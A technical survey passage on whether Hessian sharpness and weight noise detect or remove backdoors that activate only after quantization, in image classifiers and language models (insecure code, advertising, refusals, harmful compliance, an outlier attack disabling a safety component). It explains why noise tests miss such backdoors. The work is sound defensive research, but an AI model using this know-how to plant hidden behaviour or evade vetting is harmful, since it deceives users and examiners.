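Up to a noise level of 0.010, the results fit a trace of about 1,600. By 0.030, the loss has risen four times as much as that trace predicts, so measuring at larger noise levels gives information that the trace does not. This information may also be more useful, because in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, measures taken over larger distances were often better predictors of performance on new data.

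A non-zero gradient also changes the loss on each draw by a random amount, which averages to zero and has a standard deviation of σ times the length of the gradient. Suppose that length is 1, the trace is 100 and σ is 0.001. Curvature then raises the loss by 0.00005 on average, while the gradient shifts each draw up or down by about 0.001, twenty times as much. The examiner would need about 1,600 draws to reduce the error to half of the rise. The gradient's contribution cancels exactly if the examiner uses each draw twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted.

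The formula also fails when the examiner records only whether a behaviour is present, because the failure rate stays near zero at small σ and then climbs, instead of growing as σ² from the start. Suppose a model answers a question correctly when the right option scores highest, that this option leads by 2 points, and that noise changes the lead with a standard deviation of 200σ. At σ = 0.001 the standard deviation is 0.2, so a wrong answer would require a change of ten standard deviations, which practically never happens. Wrong answers occur in about 2% of draws at σ = 0.005 and 16% at σ = 0.01.

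Benchmark scores can fall abruptly as noise increases. On Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, Chen and colleagues recorded a coding score of 0.88 without noise, 0.80 at σ = 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. A measure based on the probabilities the model assigns to text changed smoothly. Similarly, an attack success rate can stay at zero while the planted behaviour becomes steadily more likely. If an examiner knows which behaviour to look for, recording its probability gives earlier warning than counting how often it appears. Masud and Shefa record this probability and also sample answers as a check.

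### A million weights and one direction

Whether noise will bring out a hidden behaviour depends on where the behaviour lies in weight space. If a network has a million weights and the noise has σ = 0.01, the squared length of the noise is a sum of a million terms that average 0.0001 each. That sum is about 100, so the length is about 10, and the length hardly varies from one draw to the next.

Now choose one direction in advance, described by a list of numbers $u_i$ whose squares add up to 1. The distance that the noise moves the weights along this direction is $\sum_i u_i\varepsilon_i$. Its average is zero and its variance is

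$$\sum_i u_i^2\sigma^2 = \sigma^2,$$

so its standard deviation is 0.01. The noise is long because it has a small component in each of a million perpendicular directions.

Suppose a hidden behaviour appears only when the weights move at least 1 unit in the chosen direction. The noise moves the weights 10 units in total, but 1 unit in that one direction is 100 standard deviations from the average. The chance of a draw reaching it is less than 1 in $10^{2000}$. More seeds would not help, since the largest movement in that direction across a million draws would be only about 0.05. More noise would not help either, because at σ = 0.5 a distance of 1 unit is just two standard deviations, but the noise is 500 units long. Even by the σ² rule, the ordinary loss would rise 2,500 times as much as before, and the model would probably produce nonsense.

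Random noise is much more likely to bring out the behaviour if many directions lead to it. Suppose the behaviour appears after a total movement of 1 unit in any combination of 10,000 of the million directions. Within those 10,000 directions, the noise has a typical length of $0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1$, so about half of all draws bring out the behaviour. Gloaguen and colleagues deliberately create this kind of behaviour by adding Gaussian noise to the weights while preparing their malicious models and training the behaviour to appear at the noisy settings.

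Gan and Isola define a quantity that separates the two cases. Their solution density is the probability that a random draw raises a model's score $s$ by at least some margin $m$:

$$\delta(m) = \mathbb{P}\big[s(w+\varepsilon) \ge s(w) + m\big].$$

With five draws, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-\delta)^5$, where $\delta$ is the density. This is 67% for a density of 20% but only 5% for a density of 1%, so a test with five seeds will usually miss a behaviour that only one direction in a hundred would reveal. In clean Qwen2.5 models, Gan and Isola found that the density of improvements on reasoning tasks rose with model size. They compare large models to a thicket of specialists, each better at some tasks and worse at others.

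Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but doubt the geometric explanation. They generated thousands of noisy copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote, which raised accuracy on a number puzzle from 67% to 91%. Adding noise to a single component of one block recovered at least 85% of that gain. On a mathematics benchmark, they left the weights unchanged and added fixed random numbers to the model's output scores, again selecting the best versions and combining their answers by vote. This raised accuracy from 63% to 81%, whereas adding noise to all the weights raised it to 75%. The results suggest that a behaviour may be common among nearby weight settings partly because many different weight changes can shift the output in much the same way. A higher score under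 noise is therefore weak evidence about where a behaviour lies in the weights, especially when the examiner has picked the best of many noisy copies.

### Why rounding and fine-tuning are different

In the single-direction example, a worst-case search would reach the behaviour by following the gradient for 1 unit, but only if its loss measures that behaviour. An examiner who does not know what to look for can only search for the direction that most damages ordinary performance, which may be unrelated to the hidden behaviour.

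Rounding involves no search, but its errors are not random either, because they depend on the released weights, which an attacker chooses. If rounding moves each of the million weights by 0.01, the total change again has length 10. Along a direction to which every weight contributes equally, the component of that change has a standard deviation of 0.01 if the signs of the errors are random, as before, but it is the full 10 units if every sign matches the direction. Rounding can therefore greatly change a model's behaviour even when random noise of the same size leaves it untouched.

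The signs of the weight changes affect the loss even when no attacker chooses them. In the two-weight example, raising both weights by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.035, but raising one and lowering the other increases it by only 0.015. A noise test measures the average, 0.025. *Up or Down?* (2020), a paper on better rounding methods, explains this effect through the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. In its experiment, 48 out of 100 random choices of rounding up or down worked better than rounding each weight to the nearest value.

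Masud and Shefa found that quantization changed the behaviour of a language model that nobody had designed to change this way. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a preference for pandas by training it on number sequences from a copy that had been told to prefer pandas. When asked for its favourite animal, the model answered "panda" with a probability of about 55%, against 17% in control models. One common 4-bit format raised this probability to 64% and another lowered it to 29%, although the sizes of their rounding errors differed by no more than 4%. When the researchers randomly shuffled the first format's errors within groups of 64 weights, the gap between the model and the controls ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 times its original size, depending on the shuffle.

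That range also shows why using few seeds is risky. Chen and colleagues plotted only one random direction for each model because benchmark scores barely depended on the choice. A trained-in preference can evidently vary much more, though not in every model. When Masud and Shefa trained the same preference into models through text that openly mentioned pandas, the two 4-bit formats barely changed it.

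Fine-tuning moves the weights much less than noise does, but the training data determine the direction. Noise with σ = 0.003 moves the weights of Qwen2.5-7B by about 251 units. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning the model on general instructions moved them by about 3 units, and that ten steps of training on harmful requests moved them by only 0.071. Yet along the direction of those ten steps, the model's safety collapsed quickly while its other abilities survived. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.003 along that direction, so a random draw would have to be 24 standard deviations out to move the weights as far along it as the ten steps did.

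In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained two kinds of adapter separately on the same tasks and measured how each shifted a model's internal signals. The average cosine similarity between the two shifts was 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For an adapter with random weights, it was 0.06.

Noise tests do say something about fine-tuning, but mostly about how much general ability it will cost. Chen and colleagues trained one small model normally and another with noise added to its weights throughout, which made it more resilient. After both had learned to follow instructions, the loss on the original kind of text had risen by 0.55 in the first and 0.40 in the second. They also derive a guarantee. If a model's average score under noise is $p$ (on a scale from 0 to 1) and fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance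 $d$ in any direction, the new average under noise is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $x$. A model that scores 90% under noise is sure to keep at least 61% after a move of length σ, but only 4% after a move of 3σ. For the ten steps of harmful training, $d/\sigma$ is about 24 and the guaranteed score is practically zero.

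## Does sharpness expose image classifiers that misbehave after quantization?

In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, Hong and colleagues built image classifiers that misbehave only after quantization. They estimated the Hessian trace of the full-precision networks and, in a separate test, added random noise to the weights. This was the first study to try both tests on such models. It covered four standard architectures (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2) and two datasets of small images, CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

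### Four kinds of misbehaviour

Developers sometimes simulate rounding during training so that a network keeps its accuracy when they quantize it. Hong and colleagues used the same technique for the opposite purpose. They took a normally trained classifier and continued training it with a two-part aim: the full-precision network should classify pictures correctly, while its rounded copies should misbehave in a chosen way. They tried four kinds of misbehaviour, with these results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10:

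| Behaviour after quantization | What the figures measure | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General collapse | Accuracy on all test images | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Failure on one class | Accuracy on that class | 98.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One misclassified image | Share of ten attempts in which the image gets the chosen wrong label | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| Backdoor | Share of images with the white square that go to the chosen class | 11.3% | 99.2% | 100% |

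A clean ResNet18 keeps its 93.6% accuracy at 8 bits and scores 84.7% at 4 bits, so ordinary rounding does not explain these failures. With ten classes, an accuracy of 10% is no better than guessing. The backdoor's 11.3% at full precision is close to the 10% expected without a backdoor, because a tenth of the test images belong to the chosen class.

At 8 bits, the narrower attacks did little damage beyond their targets. The network that failed on one class still scored 92.4% on the other nine, and the single-image attack left overall accuracy at 93.3%. At 4 bits, both attacks cut overall accuracy to 10.9%, so a routine test would catch them. Some attacks mostly failed at 8 bits. The VGG16 backdoor succeeded 29% of the time at full precision and 31% at 8 bits, and reached 96% only at 4 bits. On MobileNetV2, the single-image attack worked in one attempt out of ten at 8 bits.

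Random changes to the weights did not reproduce the attack's effect. Hong and colleagues added Gaussian noise to 40 clean AlexNets, with the same mean and standard deviation as the collapse attack's weight changes. Quantization then lowered these networks' accuracy by 0 to 13 percentage points, compared with 59 points for the compromised AlexNet at 8 bits.

### The trace of the compromised networks

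Hong and colleagues hypothesized that only the broad attacks raise the Hessian trace. To test this, they ran each attack ten times on each design, then estimated the trace of every compromised network ten times, using 200 random training images each time. Each entry below for a compromised network is the mean of these 100 estimates, followed by their standard deviation.

| CIFAR-10 networks | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 |
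|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,096 ± 63 | 6,922 ± 265 | 124 ± 5 | 844 ± 90 |
| General collapse | 1,597 ± 168 | 113,918 ± 59,188 | 12,451 ± 13,623 | 3,070 ± 1,301 |
| Failure on one class | 1,692 ± 315 | 48,813 ± 11,874 | 632 ± 89 | 4,815 ± 629 |
| One misclassified image | 1,042 ± 114 | 8,066 ± 1,999 | 431 ± 333 | 2,074 ± 1,141 |
| Backdoor | 1,123 ± 170 | 3,427 ± 1,536 | 907 ± 961 | 1,381 ± 451 |

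The two broad attacks raised the average trace on every design. The general collapse multiplied it by 100 on ResNet18, by 16 on VGG16 and by less than 4 on MobileNetV2. The standard deviation for the ResNet18 result is larger than the mean, so a few very high estimates pull up the average. The one-class attack on ResNet18 raised the trace only fivefold, but much more consistently.

On AlexNet the broad attacks raised the trace by about half, and Hong and colleagues describe the values as similar across all four attacks. Such a small rise would be useful to an examiner only if clean AlexNets differ little from one another. Hong and colleagues do not state how many clean networks they used for the first row. If they used only one per design, the row's standard deviation reflects only the choice of images. The compromised networks had also received extra training, which may account for some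 of the difference.

For backdoors, the evidence is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. Hong and colleagues write that backdoor attacks often reduce the trace, but in their figures it falls clearly only on VGG16, where it halves. It rises on MobileNetV2 and ResNet18 and hardly changes on AlexNet. The VGG16 backdoor also barely works at 8 bits, so AlexNet is a better example of a hidden danger. Its backdoored networks have an average trace of 1,123, against 1,096 for the clean ones, yet rounding to 8 bits raises the backdoor's success rate from 10% to 96%. A network can therefore have a quantization-activated backdoor without an unusual trace on ordinary images.

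No single threshold would work for all four designs, since a clean VGG16 has a higher trace than any group of compromised AlexNets or MobileNetV2s. An examiner who has a clean network of the same design could instead flag any suspect with more than three times the clean network's trace. Going by the averages, this rule would catch both broad attacks on every design except AlexNet, but it would catch the backdoor only on ResNet18.

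### Two verdicts in one paper

In its main text, *Qu-ANTI-zation* rejects the trace as a way to detect compromised models because some of them are less sensitive than clean ones. In its appendix, it concludes that a defender can use the trace to check whether a model will change greatly after quantization. These claims are compatible because the appendix is concerned only with large losses of accuracy, not with every kind of compromise.

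The second use has limited value, though. Anyone who can estimate a Hessian trace can also quantize the network and run it on test images, which takes less work and reveals a fall in accuracy from 93% to 10%. To help someone who vets a model without knowing how users will quantize it, the trace would have to predict the outcome across different rounding methods, which it cannot do. Some methods use one scale for a whole layer, and others use a separate scale for each filter (a small group of weights that detects one pattern). A ResNet18 that Hong and colleagues prepared for the first kind fell to 10.0% accuracy under it at 8 bits but kept its 93.2% under the second, even though the full-precision weights, and therefore the trace, were the same in both cases.

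Hong and colleagues also tried a quantization method that uses the loss surface's curvature (the Hessian) to choose the rounding and limit the loss of accuracy, but their compromised ResNet18 still scored only 9% at 4 bits.

### Raising the trace on purpose

If sharpness made these attacks work, an attacker could just train a network to be sharp. Hong and colleagues tried this on AlexNet by rewarding a high Hessian trace during training, without simulating any rounding.

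| AlexNet on CIFAR-10 | Full precision | 8 bits | 6 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.2% | 83.2% | 82.7% | 81.2% | 72.9% |
| Trained for a high trace | 82.6% | 82.4% | 79.9% | 65.9% | 26.1% |
| Trained to collapse after rounding | 81.2% | 22.3% | 30.5% | 32.6% | 32.7% |

The sharp network lost almost no accuracy at 8 bits, so high curvature did not reproduce the attack at that precision. It did make the network fragile at 4 bits, where accuracy fell even lower than in the network trained to collapse. The experiment covers only one design, and Hong and colleagues could not target a trace above 2,000 without reducing full-precision accuracy. Their collapse attack produced far higher traces on VGG16 and ResNet18.

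A rough calculation with the previous section's formula suggests why the number of bits matters so much. On average, small random weight changes with standard deviation $\sigma$ raise the loss by $\sigma^2/2$ times the trace. No weight in Hong and colleagues' ResNet18s is larger than 1.19. With one scale per layer, the steps of an 8-bit grid are therefore at most 1.19/127, or about 0.009, and the rounding errors have a standard deviation of at most about 0.0027. For the collapsing networks' average trace of 12,451, the formula gives a rise in loss of about 0.05. A classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3, so random errors would hardly disturb the network, even though its trace is 100 times that of a clean network. It collapses at 8 bits because training has arranged the weights so that their rounding errors combine to raise the loss.

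At 4 bits the steps are 18 times as wide, which multiplies σ² by about 330. The formula then gives a rise in loss of 15 for the collapsing network and 0.15 for a clean one. These values are too high because the calculation assumes the widest possible grid for every layer, and the formula is unreliable for such large changes. But even if σ were three times smaller, the collapsing network's loss would rise by about 1.7, so its sharpness alone may be enough to ruin it at 4 bits, whatever the signs of the errors.

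The calculation also omits the rounding of signals passing between layers, because the loss surface is defined over the weights alone. Hong and colleagues' quantization rounds both. The change to the signals seems to affect the backdoor. One quantization method reduced the ResNet18 backdoor's success rate to 25% at 8 bits, but the rate was 88% when the researchers disabled the method's clipping of extreme signals.

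### Noise and fine-tuning as treatments

Hong and colleagues tried to remove the hidden behaviour with noise. They added random changes, the same size as the rounding errors, to ResNet18's full-precision weights, then quantized the network. In a separate trial, they fine-tuned the whole network on a small part of the training data. They ran each treatment ten times and averaged the results.

| Treatment before quantization | Collapse attack: accuracy at 8 bits | Collapse attack: accuracy at 4 bits | Backdoor success at 8 bits | Backdoor success at 4 bits |
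|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 10.0% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 92.0% | 13.1% | 97.8% | 98.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 93.4% | 85.7% | 11.0% | 10.3% |

The results for the collapse attack fit the calculation above. At 8 bits, noise breaks up the arrangement of the rounding errors, and the random errors that remain do little harm. At 4 bits, the rounding errors are larger, and the network is so sharp that errors of this size do harm in almost any direction.

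They also suggest that noise would be a poor way to expose this attack in the released model. The network scores 92% after both noise and 8-bit rounding, so it must tolerate random changes of this size without misbehaving. An examiner who added the same amount of noise and measured accuracy at full precision would probably see nothing unusual.

The backdoor survived noise at both precisions, but this does not hold for every classifier. Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) repeated the test in *Quantization as a Malicious Task* on backdoors built with Hong and colleagues' method. The table gives the backdoor's success rate after 8-bit quantization, with ordinary accuracy in brackets.

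| Network and images | No noise | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13, CIFAR-10 | 96.6% (88.4%) | 46.9% (91.5%) | 73.9% (81.3%) |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 98.2% (90.2%) | 65.3% (92.2%) | 25.6% (92.2%) |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 98.7% (86.4%) | 98.4% (86.6%) | 34.6% (66.2%) |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 99.7% (58.8%) | 4.9% (59.2%) | 96.3% (3.3%) |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | 97.5% (46.8%) | 54.7% (46.8%) | 99.4% (0.8%) |

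A defender without the trigger can see only the accuracies in brackets. A sensible rule would be to use the larger noise level if the network stays accurate under it, and the smaller one otherwise. That would leave attack success rates anywhere from 5% to 98%, and the defender could not tell where in that range a network fell. The very high rates at σ = 0.01 on Tiny ImageNet probably come from networks so damaged by the noise that they give nearly every picture the same label.

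At 4 bits, Yang and colleagues' results agree with the original ones. The ResNet18 backdoor on CIFAR-10 succeeded about 97% of the time at every noise level they tried. Among the five classifiers, noise brought the success rate below 74% only in one whose accuracy had fallen to 3%.

### Are these networks in an unstable region?

Because fine-tuning worked against their attacks, Hong and colleagues inferred that the attacks may push a network into an unstable region of the loss surface, and that further training returns it to a stable one. This explanation fits the collapsing ResNet18 fairly well, since its trace is high and small random changes prevent the collapse at 8 bits. It fits the backdoor badly, since the AlexNet backdoor leaves the trace unchanged and the ResNet18 backdoor withstood random noise in the original test. Hong and colleagues did not report the trace after fine-tuning,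 which would have tested the idea directly.

Fine-tuning removes the problem less reliably than their table suggests. When they retrained only the last layer of a collapsing network for a new task, the network scored about 74% at full precision and 20–24% after quantization. A user who adapts a downloaded classifier this way, which is common and takes little compute, therefore keeps the problem. For backdoors, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) found in *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation* that defences based on further training gave unstable results. They suggest that the compromised network already fits ordinary images so well that more training on them barely changes the weights that matter.

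The same group offers a different explanation of the backdoor, that the attacker chooses weights whose rounding errors together produce it. Li, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest is Not Dearest*, tested this on ResNet18 networks with a related backdoor. They reversed the rounding for the 10% of neurons with the largest errors, and the attack's success rate at 8 bits fell almost to zero. If a weight lies about halfway between two grid values, reversing its rounding changes the sign of its error but barely changes its size. At 4 bits the results fluctuated much more, and the reversal could seriously reduce ordinary accuracy.

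Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. They calculated each weight's rounding error, moved the weights slightly in the opposite direction, and then quantized the network. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet18, this cut the backdoor's success rate from 97.5% to 1.7% at 4 bits, whereas random noise had almost no effect. When triggered images are available, their procedure uses them to choose how far to move the weights, so a defender without the trigger might get worse results. In one model they also shuffled the correction within each layer, which preserves its size but changes its direction. The shuffled correction had to be two to four times as large as the original to have its best effect.

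These experiments suggest that the misbehaviour depends on the direction in which the weights move rather than on general instability. A backdoored network can lie in an ordinary part of the loss surface and still misbehave at a point a short distance away, along a line the attacker has chosen. According to Yang and colleagues, the behaviour appears gradually as the weights move along that line from their released values to their rounded ones. The Hessian trace can easily miss a single direction like this.

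### Later measurements of sensitivity

The traces in *Qu-ANTI-zation* appear to be the only published Hessian measurements on classifiers with hidden behaviour that quantization activates. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue are higher in backdoored classifiers than in clean ones, but its backdoors are already active at full precision.

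The closest later work uses first derivatives. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, reproduced Hong and colleagues' backdoor and asked how far the weights must move before a prediction can change. Let $m$ be the margin, the gap between the score of the correct class and the next highest score. Let $K$ be the fastest rate at which the scores can change as the weights move. Any change $\delta$ to the weights that alters the prediction must then satisfy

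$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,K}.$$

Unlike the trace, this guarantee holds in every direction, including one an attacker has chosen. Evans and Tanner tried it on one image and a ResNet18 whose backdoor appears after pruning, which sets a share of the weights to zero. The margin was 2.55 and they estimated $K$ at about 564, so the guarantee covered any weight movement shorter than 0.0032. The prediction actually changed when pruning had moved the weights by 0.091, nearly 30 times as far.

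The guaranteed distance is far too short to show that a network is safe to quantize. ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, so rounding errors of 0.0001 per weight would move the network by 0.33, a hundred times the guaranteed distance. The guarantee also applies to one image at a time, so to rule out a backdoor, an examiner would have to compute it for images that contain the trigger.

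## Does Gaussian noise expose or remove quantization-activated behaviour in language models?

Adding Gaussian noise to a language model's weights before quantization often removes a planted behaviour, but there is little evidence that noise exposes one. Both results follow from how rounding affects individual weights.

### Crossing a rounding boundary

The full-precision models that round to the same quantized model form a box, with one side for every weight. Suppose the largest weight in a block has size $s$, and the list of allowed values includes the neighbours $a_{j-1}$, $a_j$ and $a_{j+1}$. A weight then rounds to $a_j$ if it lies between

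$$s\,\frac{a_{j-1}+a_j}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad s\,\frac{a_j+a_{j+1}}{2},$$

provided that $s$ stays the same. Small movements of billions of weights can add up to a large change in behaviour, so one box can hold both a harmful model and a harmless one.

Some models have wider rounding intervals than others, which gives an attacker more room to work in. Egashira and colleagues compared Phi-2, a small general-purpose language model, with StarCoder-1B, a small model for writing code. Phi-2's intervals were almost twice as wide because it has more large weights. Their attack opened a gap in code security of up to 80 percentage points between the full-precision and quantized versions of Phi-2, compared with 56 points for StarCoder-1B. They suggest inspecting a model's weights to judge how vulnerable it is, but this wouldn't reveal whether anyone has already attacked it.

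Adding Gaussian noise before quantization can change the value a weight rounds to. On a grid with a step of 0.01, the boundary between the allowed values 0 and 0.01 is 0.005, so a weight of 0.0049 rounds to 0. With noise of σ = 0.001, that weight crosses the boundary if it rises by more than 0.0001, a tenth of a standard deviation, which happens about 46% of the time. A weight of 0.001 also rounds to 0, but it is four standard deviations from the boundary and crosses it about once in 30,000 draws. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, about 8% of them change their rounded value at σ = 0.001, compared with 0.8% at σ = 0.0001 and 63% at σ = 0.01.

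The weights that cross a rounding boundary most easily also have the largest rounding errors. Without noise, the weight of 0.0049 always rounds to 0, an error of 0.0049. With noise, it rounds to 0.01 in 46% of draws and to 0 in the rest, averaging 0.0046, close to its released value. Noise therefore cancels much of the error on average, and the sign of the remaining error is more random. An attack that needs the errors to combine in a chosen direction loses part of its effect. For evenly spread weights, noise with σ = 0.001 removes about 42% of the movement in the original direction, and noise with σ = 0.0001 removes about 5%.

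By this reasoning, noise moves the quantized model back towards the released one, so it should not be expected to make the quantized model safer than the released model.

### The Phi-2 experiment

Egashira and colleagues prepared a Phi-2 model that writes secure code at full precision and insecure code after quantization. They tested it for four kinds of flaw in Python code and measured the share of completions in which an automatic scanner found no vulnerability. They then added noise to the released weights and tested the model before and after 8-bit rounding. The last two columns give its score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems that checks whether the code works.

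| σ | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, 8 bits | HumanEval, full precision | HumanEval, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0% | 18.5% | 48.7% | 43.6% |
| 0.0001 | 97.9% | 32.6% | 48.8% | 47.0% |
| 0.001 | 98.4% | 97.5% | 48.0% | 47.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% | 98.8% | 9.8% | 13.8% |

At σ = 0.001 the gap in security almost disappears and the model programs as well as before. At σ = 0.01 the security scores are even higher, but they mean little because the model can barely program any more, and the scanner may find no vulnerabilities in broken code.

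The second column shows why adding noise can repair the model but not detect the hidden behaviour. At σ = 0.0001, the full-precision model still looked safe, while its 8-bit version wrote insecure code about two-thirds of the time. None of the noise levels made the full-precision model look worse. An examiner who added noise to the released weights and tested them without rounding would have passed this model at every noise level.

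Egashira and colleagues warn that noise may have effects that benchmarks do not measure, and they want these effects studied before anyone builds noise into quantization software.

### The best noise level depends on the model

Many people who run language models at home download them in GGUF, a file format for programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama. Its popular "k-quant" formats adjust the scale of each block to reduce the overall rounding error, so changing one weight can alter how its neighbours round. This makes the exact edges of the box impractical to calculate. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, showed that an attacker can manage with an estimate. They also tried noise as a defence. These are their results for two models after 4-bit k-quant rounding:

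| σ | Qwen2.5-3B: secure code | Qwen2.5-3B: HumanEval | Llama-3.1-8B: secure code | Llama-3.1-8B: HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 44.9% | 20.0% | 36.5% |
| 0.0001 | 18.3% | 43.6% | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| 0.001 | 77.2% | 42.4% | 98.3% | 35.0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Before any attack, the two models wrote secure code 69.3% and 71.5% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B exceeded its original rate with noise at σ = 0.0001, but Qwen2.5-3B needed ten times as much. Using σ = 0.001 for both would also have worked, but it would have lowered Llama-3.1-8B's HumanEval score by about three points. Egashira and colleagues found that the best noise level varied more between models than between formats, and they could not predict it without trying several.

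The similarity between formats is surprising because a coarser grid should require more noise. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average rounding interval was about 0.0007 wide in an 8-bit format and 0.0070 wide in NF4, a 4-bit format. Yet noise with σ = 0.0001 raised the rate of secure code from 5.5% to 23.2% at 8 bits and from 3.3% to 28.1% in NF4. Noise with σ = 0.001 raised it to about 85% in both.

The attacker's own training may explain this. When a training step pushes a weight out of its interval, the procedure moves the weight back to the edge. Even slight noise then has a 50% chance of pushing that weight out of the interval, however wide the interval is. If such weights matter most to the attack, the earlier example, which used evenly spread weights, is a poor guide to how much noise a defender needs.

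The 8-bit results also confirm that the direction of a weight change can matter more than its size. Rounding alone cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-3B wrote secure code from 87.9% to 5.5%, although a rounding interval of 0.0007 gives errors of only roughly 0.0002 per weight. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.001 is about five times as large, but the full-precision model still wrote secure code 84.5% of the time with that noise added.

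A defender who knows nothing about the attack could pick the largest σ that barely reduces the model's ordinary ability. If the limit is a three-point loss on HumanEval at full precision, this rule gives 0.001 for Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-3B and 0.0001 for Llama-3.1-8B, all sensible choices. However, the three-point limit was chosen in hindsight, and the same kind of rule worked badly on the image classifiers in the previous section.

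### Is noise unreliable?

Yang and colleagues call noise "unstable and attack-dependent". They compared it with the directed correction from the previous section, which moves the weights against their rounding errors. Their main example of noise failing on a language model is StarCoder-1B, which was prepared to write insecure code after quantization. Each row of the table is a separately prepared model, and the figures show how often it writes secure code. FP4 is another 4-bit format.

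| Format | Released model, full precision | Quantized | Noise, then quantized | Directed correction, then quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 49% | 2.7% | 48.4% | 77% |
| FP4 | 76.8% | 3.4% | 66.9% | 90.0% |
| NF4 | 79.7% | 4.7% | 63.9% | 88.8% |

The released model wrote secure code only 49% of the time, and at 8 bits noise brought the quantized model to within a percentage point of that rate. Noise clearly fell short of it only at 4 bits, by 10 points in FP4 and 16 in NF4. The directed correction did better than noise at 8 bits because it can move the weights past their released values, away from the harmful ones.

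Yang and colleagues also used a single noise level, σ = 0.001, for all their language models because it had worked best on Phi-2. Given how much the best level varied in *Mind the Gap*, another σ might have done better on StarCoder-1B.

Noise removed most of the quantization-activated behaviour in the other language model tested, Gemma-2B. Without a defence, quantized versions set up to advertise McDonald's named it in 80–93% of answers, and noise reduced this to less than 3%. In versions set up to refuse harmless requests, noise reduced refusals from 26–61% to 4–7%. In FP4, noise left fewer refusals than the directed correction did, 3.7% against 10.3%. But noise also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The advertising model's score in NF4 fell from 38.9% to 30.7%, and the directed correction lowered it by nearly as much.

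Image classifiers provide stronger evidence that the effect of noise depends on the attack. As described in the previous section, noise with σ = 0.001 left the *Qu-ANTI-zation* backdoor working on 65.3% of triggered images in an 8-bit ResNet18. The same noise cut the success rate to 6.8% for a backdoor that Yang and colleagues planted using a method adapted from the language-model attack.

### Noise against other repairs

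*ReQOR* tests language models much more broadly. It covers four models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, three attacks that keep weights inside their rounding intervals, and three planted behaviours: advertising, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. Results for each of the 36 combinations are averaged over 8-bit, NF4 and FP4 rounding. Without a defence, attack success rates ranged from 11% to 100%. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.001, the rate was below 6% in 35 combinations and 10.9% in the other.

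The paper's own repair uses 50 harmless prompts. It feeds the same input to the full-precision and rounded versions of each component, finds the main directions in which their outputs differ, and adds a high-precision correction along those directions. Another competing method, QuantGuard, searches for better choices between rounding up and rounding down. The second column below gives the highest success rate among the 36 combinations, and the third gives the range, across the four models, of the change in average MMLU score compared with quantization alone.

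| Repair | Highest remaining success rate | Change in MMLU, in points | Success rate of the outlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Noise, σ = 0.0001 | 47.6% | +0.5 to +2.7 | Not tested |
| Noise, σ = 0.001 | 10.9% | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.7% |
| Directed correction | 6.2% | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6% |
| QuantGuard | 63.0% | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4% |
| Output correction | 11.3% | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3% |

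Noise at σ = 0.001 is about as effective as the output correction against the three interval-based attacks. It is much simpler, but it reduces the model's general ability more. The output correction raises average memory use from 2.8 GiB to 4.9 GiB, though a smaller version needs only 2.9 GiB and still stops most attacks.

*ReQOR* objects that a defender can choose σ only by checking whether the attack still works. This is only partly true, because a test of ordinary ability can rule out σ = 0.01, which reduced MMLU scores to about 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers. The same test would not rule out σ = 0.0001, which preserves ability better than σ = 0.001 but is far less effective at removing some attacks.

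Too little noise can strengthen the hidden behaviour. An 8-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B model, prepared to refuse harmless requests, refused 54.7% of them without noise, 84.0% with σ = 0.0001 and 29.3% with σ = 0.001. In FP4, the same attack produced a refusal rate of only 1.3% without noise, but σ = 0.0001 raised it to 29.3%. In that case noise exposed the behaviour only in combination with rounding, and more noise suppressed it again.

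The outlier attack in the last column works differently from the others. One component of the released model suppresses a harmful behaviour that the rest of the model has learned. The attacker inserts a few very large weights into that component. During quantization, these stretch the rounding grid so far that the weights around them round to zero, which disables the component and lets the harmful behaviour appear.

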